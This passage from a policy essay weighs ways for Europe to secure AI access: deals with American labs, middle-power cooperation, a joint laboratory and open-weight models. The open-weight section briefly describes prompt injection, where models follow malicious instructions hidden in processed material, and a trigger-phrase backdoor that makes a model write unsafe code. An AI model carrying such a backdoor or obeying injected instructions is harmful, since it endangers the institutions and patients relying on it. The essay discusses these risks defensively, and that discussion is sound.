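American laboratories need the space. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic limited its paying users at busy hours in March 2026 because it lacked capacity. In May it agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing until 2029. If it had a lease of that size in Europe, an order closing the site could cost it $15 billion a year.

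The cost to European taxpayers could be low. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* proposes special zones where faster permits attract private investment without much public spending. But the land, grid connections and electricity that go to an American laboratory would not be available to anyone else in Europe.

Washington's promise is the difficult part. Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that by July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A contract with a laboratory therefore does little to secure access unless the American government also agrees to it. The partnerships that ECFR lists have the same weakness, including those in which Estonia and Greece asked OpenAI to bring its models into their schools.

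At the G7 summit in June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic, von der Leyen said it was "in our mutual interest" that Europeans could safely use the best models (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). Her appeal did not guarantee access. The EU had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

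Experts disagree about how much bargaining power Europe has. Those the AI Office consulted saw substantial leverage in Europe's market, industry and strong positions in parts of the supply chain. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds only limited leverage. ASML's chipmaking machines are the obvious asset, but ECFR thinks Europe is unlikely to retaliate because it needs American military protection. Offering sites seems more promising than threatening to withhold machines, though even a good offer influences American companies more than their government.

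Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* recommends a more ambitious bargain. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with some weight in AI, such as France, Britain, Japan and Canada. Forethought wants them to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and to use the influence this preserves to get a guarantee that any later AI far beyond human ability will refuse to help either superpower crush them. A credible guarantee would address the fear of a permanent winner, which backup AI models for hospitals would not. But the middle powers would need a reliable way to check how someone else's AI will behave, and nobody has one.

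A bargain over access adds no new competitor at the frontier, but it gives the existing ones more compute, which could extend the American lead or speed up the race among American laboratories.

### Caffarra's objection

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has made an influential case for this kind of exchange. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a later essay, Leicht suggests that Europe combine its factories and industrial data with American models.

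The economist Cristina Caffarra called this idea "a narrative of vassalage" in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (November 2026). She points out that a model has to take in a factory's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence to be useful there, and she doubts that this information would stay in Europe. She also thinks the profits would go to whichever side had better alternatives, and a factory that had built its routines around one American model would no longer have any.

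Suppose a machine maker gains €10 million a year from an American model and could gain €8 million from a substitute, before paying for either. The American supplier can then charge at most €2 million a year more than the substitute costs. Five years later, switching would cost the machine maker €12 million, or €4 million a year over three years, so the supplier can charge up to €6 million a year more than the substitute costs. A contract can cap the price, but only until it expires, and Caffarra argues that long contracts rarely hold as circumstances change.

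She also cites the history of European companies that built businesses on American search engines and app stores. These platforms were supposed to give everyone fair access because they needed the websites and apps, but there were two app stores and two million apps, so each store could do without any particular developer.

In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht argues for integration, saying the best outcome is an alliance in which each country does what it is good at. He worries about what a government could do with even a few months' lead in capabilities. He thinks countries without their own frontier models will by default get most of AI's risks and few of its benefits. He does not take a fair alliance for granted, because many pressures work against it.

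His argument gives Europeans a reason to want frontier models, but it does not refute Caffarra's point about bargaining. AI Frontiers offers a better reply, proposing that Europe make agreements with American companies and also invest in its own AI. In the example above, a factory that kept the substitute running on some of its machines might cut its switching cost from €12 million to €3 million. The supplier could then raise its price by only €3 million a year, half as much as before. Caffarra's objection to deep integration with a single supplier is very strong, but it is much weaker against a deal that leaves customers able to switch.

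### Cooperation among middle powers

France alone cannot offer an AI developer a very large market, but it could do so together with Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. AI Frontiers proposes that such countries agree on how to test models, how to monitor incidents and what to require when they buy AI.

**Shared testing** would let the countries divide up the work. British specialists might examine a new model's hacking ability while a French team tested it on medical advice. A laboratory could refuse to give one small country access, but it would be more reluctant to refuse a group that included many of its customers. Britain's AI Security Institute already has much of the expertise, and its budget of about £66 million a year is very small for a group of rich countries.

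**Shared incident reporting** would work like accident reporting in aviation. If criminals used a model to attack a Japanese hospital, a Dutch hospital could learn how the attack worked before it faced a similar one. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but an agreement between countries would have to settle which details authorities could share.

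**Shared purchasing** needs more trust. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes binding, reciprocal procurement, in which Germany would treat a Canadian supplier much like a German one and Canada would do the same for German suppliers. It would start with AI for hospitals, transport and other critical services, where control can matter more than price. The EU's proposed cloud law could help by letting the Commission approve countries whose companies may compete for sensitive contracts.

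AI Frontiers goes further and suggests the Eurofighter Typhoon as a model for joint infrastructure. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the fighter jet together because none of them wanted to pay for one alone. Their joint orders gave manufacturers enough certainty about demand to invest, and European AI developers lack that certainty.

The rest of the comparison is less encouraging. France left the Eurofighter project in 1985 and built its own fighter, the Rafale. The Eurofighter entered service only in 2003, after disputes over cost and each country's share of the work. Delay matters more for an AI model, which is obsolete if it arrives two years late, while a late fighter can still fly for decades. A hospital can also stop using a disappointing model the same week, whereas air forces tend to keep what their governments have ordered.

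The Eurofighter also created a new form of dependence, because partner governments can block each other's exports. Germany held up a British sale to Saudi Arabia for years, until January 2024. Countries that built a model together might face similar disputes over who could use it.

Middle powers could also combine their positions in the supply chain. Chatham House recommends that a country with an industrial strength specialise until it is indispensable in one segment. Together, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could greatly damage American chip supplies. But South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection even more than Europe does, so they would probably not join in threats.

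Testing and incident reporting are the parts of this proposal most likely to ease a race. They bring nobody closer to the frontier and give each government better evidence about the dangers than a rival's claims would. They mainly address the fear that Americans will make all the rules, and would not keep a hospital's AI assistant running if access to it were cut off.

### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that none of them would pay for alone. People have used its name for AI projects with quite different purposes.

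In 2023, Ian Hogarth, who wrote *AI Nationalism*, made one of the most cautious proposals. Governments would confine work on the most dangerous systems to a secure "island" and forbid companies to do it elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations later designed a European institution to develop general-purpose AI that is capable, safe and trustworthy. According to guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, Leicht has considered a laboratory outside the United States that could compete at the frontier, and put its cost at $500 billion. Leicht considers anything less ambitious "sovereignty-washing".

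| Design | Approximate cost | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's island | No fixed budget | Safety |
| Centre for Future Generations | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Capability and safety together |
| Leicht's coalition laboratory | $500 billion | Frontier capability |
| European Future AI Initiative | More than €1 billion to start | New research and European talent |

The last of these, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is an official project that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing for a university. It plans to look beyond large language models and practise open science. Private partners have promised €800 million over five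 years. One founding partner is the American chip designer AMD, which is odd because the laboratory is meant to make Europe more sovereign.

The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night, or three times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. If the chips were H100s doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, they would do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations a year, or 15% of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. With chips five times as fast, the share would be about three-quarters. So EFAI could in principle train a large model, but only by giving up nearly all other uses of the chip time, and by then the American laboratories would have moved on to newer models.

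The laboratory still needs a legal structure, and the Commission has promised to speed up approval. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI mainly addresses the fear of losing talented people, and later perhaps the fear of losing profits. It would not help much if a cut-off came in the next few years. At the end of the Paris meeting where the partners launched it, President Macron said that "we can win this race" (the Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*), but at its present size the laboratory puts almost no direct pressure on OpenAI.

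EFAI's discoveries could still speed up everyone else, as Google's transformer did. If it publishes a much more efficient way to train models, the laboratories with the most chips may gain the most. Publishing better methods for testing or controlling AI would carry less of this risk. A joint laboratory's choice of research therefore matters at least as much as its budget.

Hogarth's version could end a race if every leading country joined, but the United States and China have shown no sign of wanting to. Leicht's version is the most likely to create a third competitor. CERN itself had an easier task because companies were not competing to sell the results of its research.

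### Open-weight models

A hospital can download an open-weight model today and keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, so if each takes one byte, the model needs about a terabyte of memory. Eight Nvidia H200 chips together have slightly more. At $30,000 each, they would cost $240,000, and the hospital would also have to pay for the rest of the server, electricity and staff. A large hospital group could afford this, although it would need more chips to serve thousands of doctors at once.

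Europe has several models to choose from. *Kolibri and Europe's Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes Kolibri, an open-weight reasoning model for German and English that Aleph Alpha released in October 2026. The stronger open-weight models are mostly Chinese. ECFR wants European models to become the first choice among open-weight models, and would give their developers priority in the gigafactories.

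The security risk of a Chinese model depends partly on where it runs. A Chinese company's app sends the user's text to the company, while a model downloaded to an isolated server sends nothing. A downloaded model could still be unsafe. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that programs built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. The department also promotes American AI exports, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so a buyer should test the current version instead of relying on that result.

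A deliberate trap would be harder to find. A developer could train a model to write unsafe code only when a rare phrase appears, and an inspector could not see this by looking at the trillion numbers that make up the model. The hospital can limit the damage by running the model without internet access or permission to change records. The same precautions make sense with an American model.

Open-weight models still need American chips, and a Chinese developer can stop publishing new models, which would leave Europeans with a working model that falls further behind each month. But open-weight models protect well against a sudden cut-off and against foreign access to data, and a single institution can afford them.

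Using an existing model does not add another laboratory to a race. Releasing a new one is riskier, because criminals can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Washington's reaction would depend on where the model came from. American officials who measure success by market share would probably mind more if a German ministry ran a Chinese model than if it ran one of Mistral's.

### The five proposals compared

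Some of these proposals work better when governments combine them. For example, a hospital that has already tested an open-weight model is in a stronger position when it negotiates with an American supplier.

| Proposal | Cost | Fear it answers best | Main weakness | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sovereignty | Billions of euros a year, more with space included | Sudden cut-off and foreign access to data | Still needs American chips | Small, though buying rules may provoke Washington |
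| Bargaining for access | Little public money, but much land and electricity | Exclusion from an AI economy | Washington can overrule the laboratories | No new competitor, but more compute for existing ones |
| Middle-power cooperation | Tens of millions a year for testing, far more for joint infrastructure | Rules made elsewhere | Partners disagree and move slowly | Testing and incident reporting ease it |
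| Joint public laboratory | From €1 billion to $500 billion | Loss of talent and profits | Too small to compete or too expensive to build | Depends on its size and what it publishes |
| Open-weight models | From about $240,000 for one server's chips | Sudden cut-off and foreign access to data | Behind the frontier, with some security risks | Small when Europeans use existing models, larger when they release powerful new ones |
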